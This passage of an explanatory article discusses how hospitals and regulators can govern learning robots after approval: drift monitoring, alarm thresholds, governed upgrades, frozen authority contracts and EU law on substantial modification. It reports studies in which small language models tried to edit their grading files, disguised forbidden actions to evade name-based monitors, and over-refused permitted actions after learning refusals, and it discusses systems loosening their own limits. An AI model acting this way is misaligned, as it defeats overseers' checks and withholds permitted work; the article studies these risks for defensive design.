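Once the patient is safe, the hospital can take more time to decide what to do with the robot. For a behavioural spiral, *ARC-2* first narrows the robot's tasks and orders a new evaluation. It suspends the robot if the decline continues during the evaluation, and revokes its permission only if nothing less than retraining or repair would help.

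### When the surroundings have changed

These restrictions make little sense for a robot that still behaves as it did in the tests but whose ward has changed. As with the rebuilt corridor, Eide and Holt call for recertification or a revised operational design domain instead. A restriction would provide no evidence about the changed ward, and it could stay on the robot's record and suggest a fault the robot doesn't have. A temporary speed limit during the review would still be sensible if it ends with the review.

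This rule gives a hospital a reason to blame drift on the ward rather than the robot. Suppose the meal robot's average passing distance has fallen from 1.2 to 0.9 metres. If the robot has changed, it faces restrictions, but if the ward has become busier, it can keep working during a review.

The hospital can find out by running the robot through the original test course. If it still passes people at 1.2 metres there, the ward explains the change. If it passes them at 0.9 metres, the robot has changed, possibly in part because months in crowded corridors taught its learned controller to pass closer. In that case, the hospital would need to restrict the robot and reassess it for the busier ward.

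### Automatic restriction and human expansion

*ARC-2* deliberately makes it easier for a robot to lose permissions than to gain them. A confirmed threshold breach automatically leads to a restriction. Better performance only makes the robot eligible for a review, and only if the improvement lasts for a set period, across every kind of measurement, without any adverse event. A designated body must then confirm that the improvement is genuine and would carry over to other conditions.

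Eide and Holt justify this by comparing the consequences of each mistake. If the hospital restricts a robot that is working properly, it can remove the restriction next week, but it can't undo an injury caused by a robot that it trusted too soon. This argument is convincing for the meal robot, but restricting the lifting robot is harmless only if the restriction takes effect through the steps above.

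Marín and Chaudhary have another reason, which is that a system able to relax its own thresholds can make itself look healthy. They measure the remaining margin as:

(threshold − drift) ÷ threshold

Suppose the hospital's threshold is a fall of 0.2 metres in the average passing distance, and the average has already fallen by 0.18, leaving a margin of 10 per cent. If the threshold rises to 0.4 metres, the margin becomes 55 per cent, although the robot behaves as before. Marín and Chaudhary worry that attackers could cause such a change, so they reject designs in which a system recovers from a violation by relaxing its own limits. They would have it stop and notify a person instead.

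### RiskGate and the option of stopping

RiskGate, which Marín and Chaudhary presented in April 2026, applies this principle to software agents. A component called Autopilot controls four thresholds. Two concern drift in the agent's actions, one concerns unequal treatment of different groups, and one triggers an emergency switch to safer settings. At any moment, Autopilot may choose from:

R = {u′ : u′ ≤ u} ∪ {STOP}

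Here u is the list of current thresholds and u′ is the new list. Each threshold can only stay the same or fall. Autopilot tightens the thresholds when the agent's overall health score, which runs from −1 to +1, drops below 0.3, when it predicts that the agent will soon reach a limit, or when the agent has already crossed one. Each threshold has a minimum value. If tightening would take a threshold below its minimum while the agent is at the edge of its permitted states, Autopilot selects STOP.

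Marín and Chaudhary prove that Autopilot always has a safe option. It can leave the thresholds unchanged while the agent is inside its permitted states, and choose STOP if the agent reaches the edge. This policy never takes the agent outside its permitted states, because the theorem counts a stopped agent as being in one.

The RiskGate paper rightly calls its theorem "deliberately weak". A meal robot that shut down on its first morning and never moved again would satisfy it. The theorem proves even less for the lifting robot, because its definition of safety includes stopping with a patient in the air. RiskGate wasn't designed for robots, but anyone who adapts it would need to replace STOP with a procedure that can reach a safe state from any point in the task.

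A more useful theorem would show that the agent can keep working within its limits. Marín and Chaudhary suggest that this requires:

ν ≥ C · β

In this condition, ν is the fastest rate at which Autopilot can tighten the thresholds, β is the fastest rate of drift, and C depends on the safety margins and on how strongly tighter thresholds affect the agent. They expect tighter thresholds to block more unusual actions and so bring the mix of actions back towards the reference. They haven't tested this condition, and they report no measured detection or false-alarm rates for RiskGate.

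A learning robot's controller may keep proposing close passes however many the monitor blocks. It would improve only if it learned from the monitor's interventions.

Autopilot also can't correct its own excessive caution. That has to be done by a person or by a separate learning component, which chooses each drift threshold from seven or eight options. Marín and Chaudhary describe this component as a slower way to reduce restrictions and consider it compatible with their principle because it responds to accumulated evidence. But it lets RiskGate as a whole loosen a threshold without a human decision. The component's scoring system deducts two points for a false alarm and only one for a missed anomaly, so frequent false alarms would push it towards looser thresholds, and would put similar pressure on hospital staff.

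### When ten out of eleven alarms are false

Suppose robots drift on one in every 1,000 robot-days, where a robot-day is one robot working for one day. The hospital's detector catches 95 per cent of these cases and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other days, which is RiskGate's default target. In 100,000 robot-days, the detector raises 95 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. As with behavioural spirals, most alarms are false because real cases are so rare.

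A hospital with ten robots would have an alarm about every nine days, but a real alarm only about every three and a half months. After the first few inspections find nothing, a busy ward manager will want fewer alarms, and the easiest way to get fewer is to raise the threshold.

The table shows the effect, assuming that the detector's readings follow a bell curve and that drift shifts the whole curve upwards.

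| False alarms on healthy days | Alarms in 100,000 robot-days | Real alarms | Cases missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,094 | 9% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 181 | 45% | 19 |
| 0.01% | 70 | 86% | 40 |

At the highest threshold, the detector misses eight times as many cases. It still appears to have improved, because the staff, who notice every false alarm, are interrupted far less often and most of the alarms are real. Nobody notices a missed case until something else goes wrong.

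The table exaggerates the harm in one respect. Drift lasts, so a detector that misses it on the first day may catch it on the second or third. Raising the threshold may be the right decision if somebody has compared the delay in detection with the time saved. But the hospital may raise it without making that comparison, just because the alarms are annoying. Or the staff may leave the threshold alone and dismiss alarms unread, or ask a technician for a way around the monitor.

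### How people move a limit that the software cannot

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk, argued that organisations tend to move towards the limit of safe work without anyone deciding to go there. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes three boundaries on how an organisation can work. Beyond the first, the organisation fails financially, and beyond the second, the workload is unacceptable. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, past which accidents may happen. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier methods, and both pressures lead towards this third boundary. Because people constantly try small variations in how they work, they are very likely to approach it over time.

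Backup protection makes this movement harder to see, because if one defence lapses while another still works, nothing happens and people carry on. Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People in different parts of the shipping company, each trying to work efficiently, had made separate decisions about matters such as passenger numbers, schedules and docking, and none of them could see the combined effect.

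In the hospital, the ward manager might raise the alarm threshold because the monitor will stop the robot at 0.5 metres anyway, while a technician might postpone a brake inspection because the alarm would reveal any problem. The monitor's stop would then depend on uninspected brakes, and the alarm would be less likely to reveal a fault in them.

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help much, because people adapt to them. His examples include radar and anti-lock car brakes. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it, which he thought could be safer than demanding an excessive margin that erodes unpredictably. Such erosion is a problem for a system like Autopilot, which can only tighten its limits, because staff look for an override when a monitor intervenes too often.

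The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how one group gradually accepted more risk before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. Vaughan (1997) reports in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, a summary of her research written for wildland firefighters, that managers had followed every launch rule. The official investigation had blamed them for breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule.

The accident began with the failure of an O-ring, a seal in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Engineers had expected no damage to these seals. When a flight came back with damaged seals, they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, partly because a second O-ring would take over if the first failed. Vaughan calls this normalizing, which means reinterpreting a sign of danger as acceptable in official decisions. The first such decision became the precedent for the next. Each further step looked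 small, and the people involved did not see where the steps were leading.

The evidence was also less clear at the time than it looked afterwards. Some flights came back undamaged after a repair, which suggested that the problem was solved. In January 1985, the worst damage so far followed three very cold nights, but the engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return. By the middle of that year, the seals were eroding on every flight, and the regularity reassured the engineers that they understood the problem.

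A hospital could make the same mistake with its robot. The fallback is a backup, like the second O-ring, and each inspection that finds nothing makes the next alarm easier to dismiss. Staff on a ward where ten out of eleven alarms are false would have a better excuse for ignoring the eleventh than NASA's engineers had, because the engineers had real damage to examine.

Neither author studied robots, and neither says how often such changes happen. Both reason largely from accidents, which leaves out the organisations that accepted small deviations and came to no harm. Their work is good evidence that a boundary can move while everyone follows the rules, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how likely this is.

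### Making the boundary harder to move

As a safeguard, the monitor can be set to accept a new threshold only if a named person has digitally signed it. Under *ARC-2*, each permission to operate must document how the hospital sets its thresholds, when it may revise them and what evidence a revision requires. *ARC-2* also calls for logs that reveal tampering. In one such design, every entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one.

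A signature shows who made a change, but not whether it was wise. NASA documented its decisions thoroughly, and that did not ensure they were good ones. The request for a signature should therefore show the total change since approval as well as the latest step. Five increases of 0.04 metres look minor one at a time, but together they raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The higher threshold would miss a fall in the average passing distance from 1.2 to 0.9 metres, which the original would have detected.

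An independent reviewer could refuse such a change, but NASA's experience shows that calling reviewers independent guarantees little. Vaughan's *System Effects* compares the loss of the shuttle Challenger with that of Columbia, which was struck by a piece of foam 17 years later. NASA held a formal review before each launch, which was adversarial and open to all. In both cases, the reviewers approved flights despite a known problem because they depended on the project teams for information. NASA's own safety staff depended on the organisation for money and authority and couldn't run tests that might challenge the teams' conclusions. An outside panel was independent but inspected too rarely.

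After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all of NASA's safety bodies. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the safety offices at its centres still got their funding from the activities they were checking. A hospital could avoid this dependence by paying its reviewer from a budget outside the robot programme. The reviewer would also need the power to order a test and access to the raw logs, including the actions the controller proposed before the monitor corrected them.

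Neither signatures nor reviewers reduce the number of false alarms, so the hospital still needs a first response that takes little time or effort, like those *ARC-2* attaches to its composite score. For example, the hospital could slow the robot and run it through a short test course the same day.

If this second test also catches 95 per cent of real cases and wrongly fails 1 per cent of healthy robots, the original 1,094 alarms leave about 100 confirmed cases, of which 90 are real. Together the two tests miss about 10 real cases in 100, whereas raising the threshold until 86 per cent of alarms were real meant missing 40. The second test is therefore a much better way to deal with false alarms, and a hospital with ten robots would need it only about every nine days. But the two tests must not share faults. If a miscalibrated laser caused the alarm, the second test should measure distances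 with something else, such as a camera above the course.

The robot also needs a way to return to full operation. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent a day, a healthy robot that works every day has three or four false alarms a year. If each one permanently cut its top speed by a tenth, four alarms would reduce the limit from 1.0 to 0.66 metres per second. Eide and Holt add that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to avoid detection instead of correcting the fault.

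*ARC-2* therefore describes a route to recovery. The robot first works in what Eide and Holt call shadow mode, where a person confirms every consequential action before the robot carries it out. It then works under full supervision for a set period and on a set range of tasks. The robot regains its permission only after an audit has examined the record of its drift, established the cause and confirmed the repair. If the hospital has revoked the robot's permission, the robot must also pass full certification again.

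The restriction would be far too much after a false alarm. If the second test finds nothing, a named person should be able to lift it the same day. Otherwise, ward staff will soon learn not to report alarms.

The length of the supervised period should depend on the fault. If the robot had been passing everybody too closely, testers could measure its new average passing distance to within about a centimetre in ten days, at 100 passes a day. A rare fault takes much longer to rule out. If the robot had misjudged patients on crutches, testers would need about 300 encounters without a failure, as in Hu's simulations, to show that it now fails in no more than 1 per cent of such encounters. A ward that admits one such patient a month would take 25 years to provide 300 different patients, so testers would have to stage most of the encounters.

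## Limiting what learning and updates may change

Monitoring for drift lets a hospital act only after its robot has changed. A governance boundary can also restrict which changes learning and updates may make. The aim is to keep a bad rule out of the robot, so that nobody has to discover it from its effects on the ward.

Suppose the hospital adds an arm to its robot for handing out drinks, and limits the grip to 30 newtons, about the weight of three kilograms. The robot normally grips with 20. A wet mug slips three times, and each time a nurse tells the robot to hold that mug a little tighter. All three corrections are sensible and stay below the limit. Overnight, the robot's software condenses them into the general rule "override grip limits when uncertain". *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule as an example of a memory that oversteps a robot's authority.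 A robot that followed it could crush a paper cup of hot tea, or the fingers of the patient holding it.

### ARC's learning modes

In ARC, Eide and Holt group robots by how they learn and cap each group's autonomy. The autonomy scale runs from A0, where a person operates the robot remotely, to A5, which has no supervision or limits and for which no robot can currently qualify.

| Learning mode | How the robot changes | Highest autonomy | When the grip rule takes effect |
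|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | it doesn't | A4 (limited high autonomy) | never |
| Gated updates | only through tested releases | A4 | with the next release, if the tests miss it |
| On-site learning | from its own work | A3 (conditional autonomy) | the next morning |
| Fleet learning | from other robots' work too | A2 (supervised task autonomy), unless each site controls its updates | the next morning, perhaps on every robot |

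In ARC's care-home example, the robot uses gated updates, and each release must pass regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse. These tests would catch the grip rule only if they included an object the robot was unsure about. If they used only dry mugs in good light, the robot would never use the rule.

The caps for on-site and fleet learning require more supervision of robots that can change between releases, but they don't restrict what a robot learns. The increase in supervision may also be small. Eide and Holt themselves warn that an A3 robot can cause harm through its own errors of judgement "over extended periods without observation". A robot that learned the grip rule on site could therefore use it for some time before anybody noticed.

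ARC then depends on the robot's record. To earn A3 in an institution, the robot needs the supervised hours and low intervention rate described earlier. It must also follow the prescribed fallback sequence in at least 98 per cent of the exceptions it meets, and have no unresolved near miss or injury. Failing these conditions, or having a near miss or minor injury, suspends its permission. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes that permission.

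In the grip case, the robot stops work if staff classify the first crushed cup as a near miss, but if they classify it as a procedural deviation, they only log it and count it against the 98 per cent.

These thresholds are still unvalidated proposals, and the 98 per cent figure has the same weakness as the intervention rate. A robot that mishandled one of 50 exceptions would just meet it, but its true failure rate could be as high as 9 per cent. Eide and Holt also haven't fully specified the logs, consistency checks and version records that would enforce the learning modes, so for now the hospital has to rely on the supplier's assurance that a frozen robot isn't learning.

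### Admitting one version at a time

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, control the changes themselves. In their design, a robot's planning software stays fixed, and skills such as grasping come in replaceable modules. A new version of a module is only a candidate until it passes four checks:

- **Interface:** can the existing planner still use the module correctly?
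- **Policy:** do the current rules cover everything the new version can do, including any extra permissions it requests?
- **Behaviour:** have its success rate, timing, retries, violations, anomalies or recoveries changed for the worse?
- **Recovery:** can the robot still stop safely and return to the old version?

A candidate update is rejected immediately if its interface fails. If its behaviour fails, it is limited to further testing, and if its recovery is weak, it may run only with a rollback ready. An update that is acceptable in a simulator may still be unacceptable near people.

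The full process has seven stages. The software registers the candidate, runs the four checks, and tests it in an isolated sandbox with added noise, delays and tool failures. The candidate then enters shadow deployment, where it receives the same live inputs as the current version but doesn't control the arm, whereas a robot in *ARC-2*'s shadow mode does act. The last three stages are activation, monitoring, and, if the new version drifts, rollback to the previous one with a record for auditors.

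The sandbox offers the best chance of catching the grip rule, because noisy sensor readings would make the robot uncertain. The interface check would miss it, since the planner uses the module as before. The policy check might also miss it, because it compares a module's declared permissions with the rules, and a module that learned from a nurse's corrections might not declare any extra force. Shadow deployment could show the candidate proposing 45 newtons where the current version used 20, but not whether the cup would have broken.

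All this assumes that the rule arrives in a new version of a module. The robot also has an episodic memory, a store of past events, which the design does not hold fixed. If a rule in that memory changed the robot's grip, there would be no new version to check.

#### What the simulation found

Qin and colleagues tested the design on a simulated arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. They prepared 42 candidate upgrades, 24 of them deliberately faulty. The checks blocked 18 of the faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 good ones. Some of the faults that passed were just inside the tolerances. For example, one type raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, and the threshold was 0.05. They report that shadow deployment or later monitoring caught these.

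They then compared three ways of handling upgrades over six rounds, with 15 runs of each. These are the averages for the final round:

| | No upgrades | Install every upgrade | Governed upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

In the simulation, chance would rarely produce safety differences as large as those between the last two columns (p = 0.003 for unsafe activations and 0.016 for violations).

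The claim that governance keeps most of the benefit of upgrading is less convincing. Installing every upgrade raised the completion rate by 7.4 percentage points compared with installing none, whereas governed upgrades raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. The results are noisy, so the true share could be quite different. The gap between the two upgrade methods isn't statistically significant (p = 0.094), and the team estimates that confirming it would take 25 to 30 runs.

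The faulty candidates were also fairly easy to catch, because the team built them to match the four kinds of failure the checks cover. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the experiment, since its description of the setup gives five runs and eight rounds. Rollback succeeded in 79.8 per cent of cases where an activated upgrade drifted, so it can't be the only protection for a robot holding hot tea.

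### The governable individual

In *Governable Individuals*, from the same research group, the robot may instead learn almost anything but cannot give itself more authority. At deployment, the operator freezes a contract that lists the robot's purpose, prohibited actions, maximum authority, skills, permitted bodies and authorised updaters. A hash of this contract serves as the robot's identity. Unlike a hash of the learned model, it changes only when the contract does.

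A monitor checks each proposed action's effect, such as what it reads, alters or spends, not its name. The robot can learn freely within the contract. Any change that would widen the contract, including a new body or a new model supplier, needs the operator's digital signature. Changes that narrow it need no signature, as in *ARC-2* and RiskGate.

This design might well let the grip rule into the robot's memory. Qin and colleagues want auditors to be able to see when experiences become general rules, and they say such a rule may not create new authority. But the most dependable safeguard is the monitor, which later refuses the robot's proposal to use 45 newtons because the contract allows only 30, regardless of how the robot arrived at that proposal. The rule remains in memory, however, so the robot may propose the same force the next time it handles a wet mug.

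The companion report, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, proves a bound on the chance that the robot ever exceeds its authority in n checks:

P(any breach) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The first term is the chance that the effect verifier, the part of the monitor that works out what an action would do, wrongly allows at least one breach. The second covers actions that bypass the monitor, and the third covers a forged contract being accepted as the original. As in the proof for a fixed boundary, no term depends on how bad the robot's learned rules are, provided the learning software can't write to the contract or the monitor.

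The verifier therefore has to be sound, meaning that it never underestimates an action's effects. Even a very small error rate adds up. If a verifier made ten checks a second and let through an average of one breach per million checks, with each error independent of the others, it would have about a 25 per cent chance of letting through at least one breach in an eight-hour shift.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that no verifier can be sound for every possible program, because no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. They recommend restricting agents to a limited set of actions whose effects software can trace. Grip force suits this approach, since a sensor can measure it. But if the safe limit is 30 newtons on a mug and 5 on a patient's hand, the verifier has to know what the arm is holding. That probably requires learned perception, which may be wrong.

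### Can training or testing replace the contract?

A hospital wouldn't need the contract if it could train the robot to reliably refuse forbidden actions, or if it could detect every dangerous change by testing. Qin and colleagues tested both approaches on language models and concluded that neither was sufficient. Their tests used software tasks and written decisions, not physical robots.

In the first experiment, two small models had to repair faulty code while the system kept reporting that their work was still failing. Each model tried to edit its grading file in 27 to 31 per cent of runs overall, and in all 12 runs on the task where it did so most often. A monitor that judged actions by their effects blocked every attempt.

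The team then tried to disguise forbidden actions, for example by giving a protected file a second name. A monitor that checked only names allowed 75 per cent of 32 attempts, whereas one that also traced which files the program opened allowed none. The attempts covered only eight disguises, each applied to four kinds of forbidden action, so the result is little evidence of how well the second monitor would block a new disguise.

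To test learned refusal, the team had three small models each derive a general principle from actions the monitor had refused, then presented them with new temptations. In a control condition, the team shuffled the reasons for refusal across tasks.

| Model | Forbidden proposals with no memory of refusals | With its own principle | With mixed-up reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34% | 0% | 0% |
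| Qwen | 43% | 26% | 22% |
| Phi | 55% | 43% | 28% |

The mixed-up reasons worked at least as well as the real ones, so the models had probably become more cautious in general instead of learning the operator's specific rule. Each model had only seven new tasks, too few for any of the improvements to be statistically significant. In another test, Mistral's principle cut violations from 86 to 11 per cent but also made the model refuse 26 per cent of permitted actions. A hospital robot that learned this way might stop crushing cups only because it refused to pick them up.

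Two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, committed no violations and refused no permitted actions, with or without a taught principle. *Governable Individuals* treats this as another failure of learned refusal because the operator's principle made no difference, but a model that had already learned to refuse properly would produce the same result. The test was too easy to show whether these models would remain as restrained under harder conditions, so the evidence against learned refusal comes mainly from the small models.

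The theoretical argument against relying on behavioural tests is stronger than the experimental evidence. A fixed test can detect only changes that affect the answers to its questions, so a test without a slippery mug won't reveal the grip rule. In the experiment, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered all 24 questions correctly in each of three rounds, so the test couldn't have revealed a supplier swapping one for the other. However, the correct answer was always option A, so a program that chose A every time would also have matched them.

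Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that the operator may freeze the wrong contract, either so tight that the robot is useless or so loose that it never requires a signature. They know of no demonstration in which one robot has operated under such a contract for its whole working life. They disclose that they built the systems they use as examples.

### What slower change costs

Freezing a robot is the easiest way to keep the grip rule out, but it also blocks improvements. *Governable Individuals* cites ASPIRE, an NVIDIA system that writes and tests its own robot skills. ASPIRE raised its success rate on long, unfamiliar tasks from 4 to 31 per cent without human involvement. A frozen robot would miss such gains and, as Nguyen and colleagues warn, become less suited to its work over time.

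Checking each version allows some improvement but takes time, mostly to gather evidence. In the physics simulation, processing a candidate took only 2 to 5 seconds. On the ward, as with the patients on crutches, it takes about 300 handovers without a failure to rule out a fault that affects more than 1 per cent of them. If the robot hands out 50 drinks a day, each update needs six days of shadow deployment.

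The same delay applies to repairs, because a supplier's correction to the grip rule is also a new version that might contain faults. The hospital needs a way to reduce the danger in the meantime, such as returning to the previous version or lowering the grip limit. Either is safer than rushing the correction through, so long as the robot can still hold a mug.

Nguyen and colleagues find that developers increasingly put what a robot learns into small, reversible modules instead of altering its main model. This should make rollback easier. They also find that checking changes is moving from people to world models, which are learned simulations of what would happen. A world model could shorten the six days, but it may approve the grip rule if it has never learned how a paper cup collapses.

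Reviewing and signing requests takes up the operator's attention. Ten robots that each requested two extensions of authority a week would generate about 1,000 requests a year, and the operator would soon stop reading them. Qin and colleagues warn that signing can become a ritual. They suggest lighter approval for routine changes within limits agreed in advance, and full scrutiny for anything new.

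### Permitted changes that add up

If the robot receives ten updates that each raise its average grip by 0.5 newtons, the average goes from 20 to 25 newtons. That is still well below the limit of 30, but nobody has approved a total increase of 5.

The behaviour check in *Governed Capability Evolution* is vulnerable to this problem because it compares each candidate with the version now in use, like a drift monitor with a moving reference. If individual grips have a standard deviation of 3 newtons and the software compares 100 grips from each version, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.42 newtons, so each change of 0.5 newtons would look like chance. Compared with 100 grips from the certified version, the total change of 5 newtons would be nearly 12 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. The fault that went undetected in the simulation shows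 the same weakness. Five upgrades that each raised the anomaly rate by 0.04 would add 0.20 in total without any of them reaching the 0.05 threshold.

Rollback doesn't solve the problem. If the tenth update causes trouble, the robot returns to the ninth, which still contains the first nine increases.

A frozen contract prevents authority from accumulating, since the limit stays at 30 newtons however many updates the robot receives. But the robot's identity hash is the same whether it grips with 20 newtons or 29. Checking the hash can confirm that the operator hasn't changed the robot's authority, but it provides no evidence that the robot still behaves as it did in the tests.

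Permitted skills can also combine to produce an effect that nobody permitted. *Governed Individuation* gives the example of a program that may read a secret and may send data over a network, but must not send the secret. On the ward, the robot might have one skill for accepting objects from patients and another for delivering objects to a bed. By combining them, it could take one patient's tablets to another. A monitor that checked only whether each skill was approved would allow this. *Governed Individuation* proves that a robot can add any number of skills without exceeding its authority, provided the verifier also counts the effects of combining them. The verifier can do this only if somebody has identified "moves an object between patients" as an effect before the robot does it.

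The testers watched a robot that gripped with about 20 newtons and never saw how paper cups fared at 29. One could argue that accumulation is harmless if the limits are right, because every behaviour inside them is then acceptable, however the robot reached it. This reasoning supports the grip limit as a protection against crushed fingers, but it does little to defend a certificate based on those tests.

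The remedy is to limit the total change as well as each step. For robots that keep learning, Eide and Holt propose in *ARC-2* to measure change against an envelope that the certifier approves in advance. The envelope is modelled on the change plans that the US regulator accepts for medical devices. If it allowed an average grip of 18 to 23 newtons, the first six increases would pass and the seventh, to 23.5, would prompt a review.

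Such an envelope works only for measured quantities. If the same updates also made the robot slightly slower to let go of a mug, and nobody recorded release times, that delay could keep growing after the grip had stopped changing.

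## How regulators treat change after approval

Eide and Holt modelled their envelope of approved changes on American medical-device law. In most other product-safety law, what matters is whether somebody has changed a product so much that it counts as a new one.

Suppose the hospital robot's manufacturer offers a new navigation model that shortens deliveries but, in tests, reduces the average passing distance from 1.2 to 0.9 metres. The 0.5-metre limit still holds, but the fallback now intervenes about a hundred times as often. Whether the robot needs a new assessment depends on which law covers it.

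### The EU's limit on tasks and movement

One line in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is the closest these laws come to a governance boundary. The line, in an annex of design requirements, applies to a machine that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can work with varying levels of autonomy. The machine's control system must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

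For the hospital robot, the task would be carrying trays and linen, and the movement space would be the two wards. A robot that learned a shortcut through the pharmacy would break the rule even if the shortcut were harmless, because the wording covers only what the machine does, regardless of what its controller has learned.

Other provisions in the same annex are close to the premises of the argument for a fixed boundary. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, even during a learning phase. Protective devices must remain fully effective or trigger a stop. On a natural reading, worn brakes would leave the robot's monitor less than fully effective.

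The limit is still weaker than a governance boundary. The Regulation doesn't require a separate component to enforce it, so a manufacturer could try to comply through training alone, although it would struggle to demonstrate compliance for software that nobody can fully verify. The manufacturer also defines the task and the space, and could define the space as the whole hospital. Inside that space, the rule doesn't stop the robot from passing everybody at 0.55 metres. If an objective is unattainable with the state of the art, the design only has to approach it as far as possible.

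The rule does not apply until 20 January 2027, when the Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive. *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from the German testing company TÜV Nord, explains that the two laws will not overlap. A robot that reaches the market on 19 January falls under the Directive, which has no rule about self-evolving behaviour. In a *Joint industry position*, manufacturers' representatives asked the European Commission to postpone the assessment rules for AI until at least 24 months after it finishes interpreting them. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Regulation do not include this delay.

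### Which robots the limit covers

It is unclear which machines are "self-evolving" because the Regulation contains no explicit technical definition, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues for a broad reading, in which a model with fixed parameters may qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells compliance services, so it has an interest in that reading, but the question matters a great deal because most humanoid robots use models with fixed parameters, as Nguyen and colleagues found. The Commission has released the first chapters of its official guide, including one on control systems, as a "Temporary and Partial Publication", according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

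The answer also affects who assesses the robot. For most machinery, the manufacturer checks its own product and declares that it complies. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that need an outside assessor. Two of them are safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in.

A navigation model that only proposes movements, with a conventional monitor checking them, would probably fall outside all six. If the monitor itself used learned software to tell people from walls, an outside assessor would probably have to examine that part. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason to keep monitors simple. But a hospital that buys a robot with a simpler monitor may be relying on a declaration that no outsider has reviewed.

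### When a changed machine counts as new

Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change has to meet four conditions to qualify:

1. Somebody makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has reached the market or entered service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
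4. It makes new protection necessary, either guards or devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

The new navigation model meets the first condition, and it meets the third because close passes become more common. If the manufacturer planned the update, it does not meet the second condition and so is not a substantial modification, no matter how much closer the robot gets to patients.

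If the manufacturer didn't plan the change, whether it counts as a substantial modification depends on the fourth condition. The robot already has a monitor, so the hospital could argue that it needs no new protection. But if an engineer decides that the overused fallback needs a second laser scanner, wired into the safety system, the same model probably becomes a substantial modification. If she lowers the top speed instead, it probably doesn't. The legal status of the change depends on the remedy she chooses, even though the drift is the same in both cases.

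Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including the new assessment. A hospital that installed another company's navigation model could be in this position. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who count as manufacturers if any change they make might affect compliance.

These rules fit gradual learning badly. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee as part of the machine's intended evolution. If the robot learns something nobody foresaw, nobody has modified it, so it is unclear who would have to do a new assessment. The manufacturer must still correct or recall a machine that it has reason to believe doesn't comply, and authorities can demand action on a machine that presents a risk even if it complies. Both measures help only after somebody has noticed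 the problem.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, which applies to AI in general, has its own definition of substantial modification for high-risk systems. A change is substantial if the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) did not plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This threshold is lower than the one for machinery because the change doesn't have to require new protection.

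Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a modification, but for systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. A provider could state, for example, that a robot may relearn its routes as long as its average passing distance stays above 1.1 metres. The new navigation model averages 0.9 metres, so the exemption would not cover it.

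Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to evaluate its "continuous compliance". Eide and Holt present *ARC-2* as a way of meeting this duty. But the Article concerns compliance with the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight, whereas they measure distance from recorded behaviour. A robot that moved from 1.2 to 0.9 metres would have drifted by their measure but could still comply with the Act.

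In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when these duties apply and to whom. The Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. The requirements for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 43 and 72 are not in the postponed sections, but in December 2026 they have little practical effect because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply.

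The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, so providers will have considerable freedom to choose what they measure.

The Omnibus made a larger change for robots by removing machinery from the direct scope of most of the Act, so Articles 43 and 72 will not apply directly to the hospital robot. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 43 is not among the rules they must reflect, so the Machinery Regulation's narrower definition of substantial modification appears to still apply.

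*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational-safety body Eurogip, points out that how much monitoring this produces will depend on the details of those future rules. Between January 2027 and August 2028, the robot may have legal limits on its task and movement space but no equivalent of Article 72 to check how it behaves within those limits.

The manufacturer may also be able to keep the navigation model out of the high-risk category. Under the Omnibus, AI is a safety component only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that solely improves efficiency or automates a task doesn't count, and the manufacturer could describe its navigation model as solely a way to shorten deliveries.

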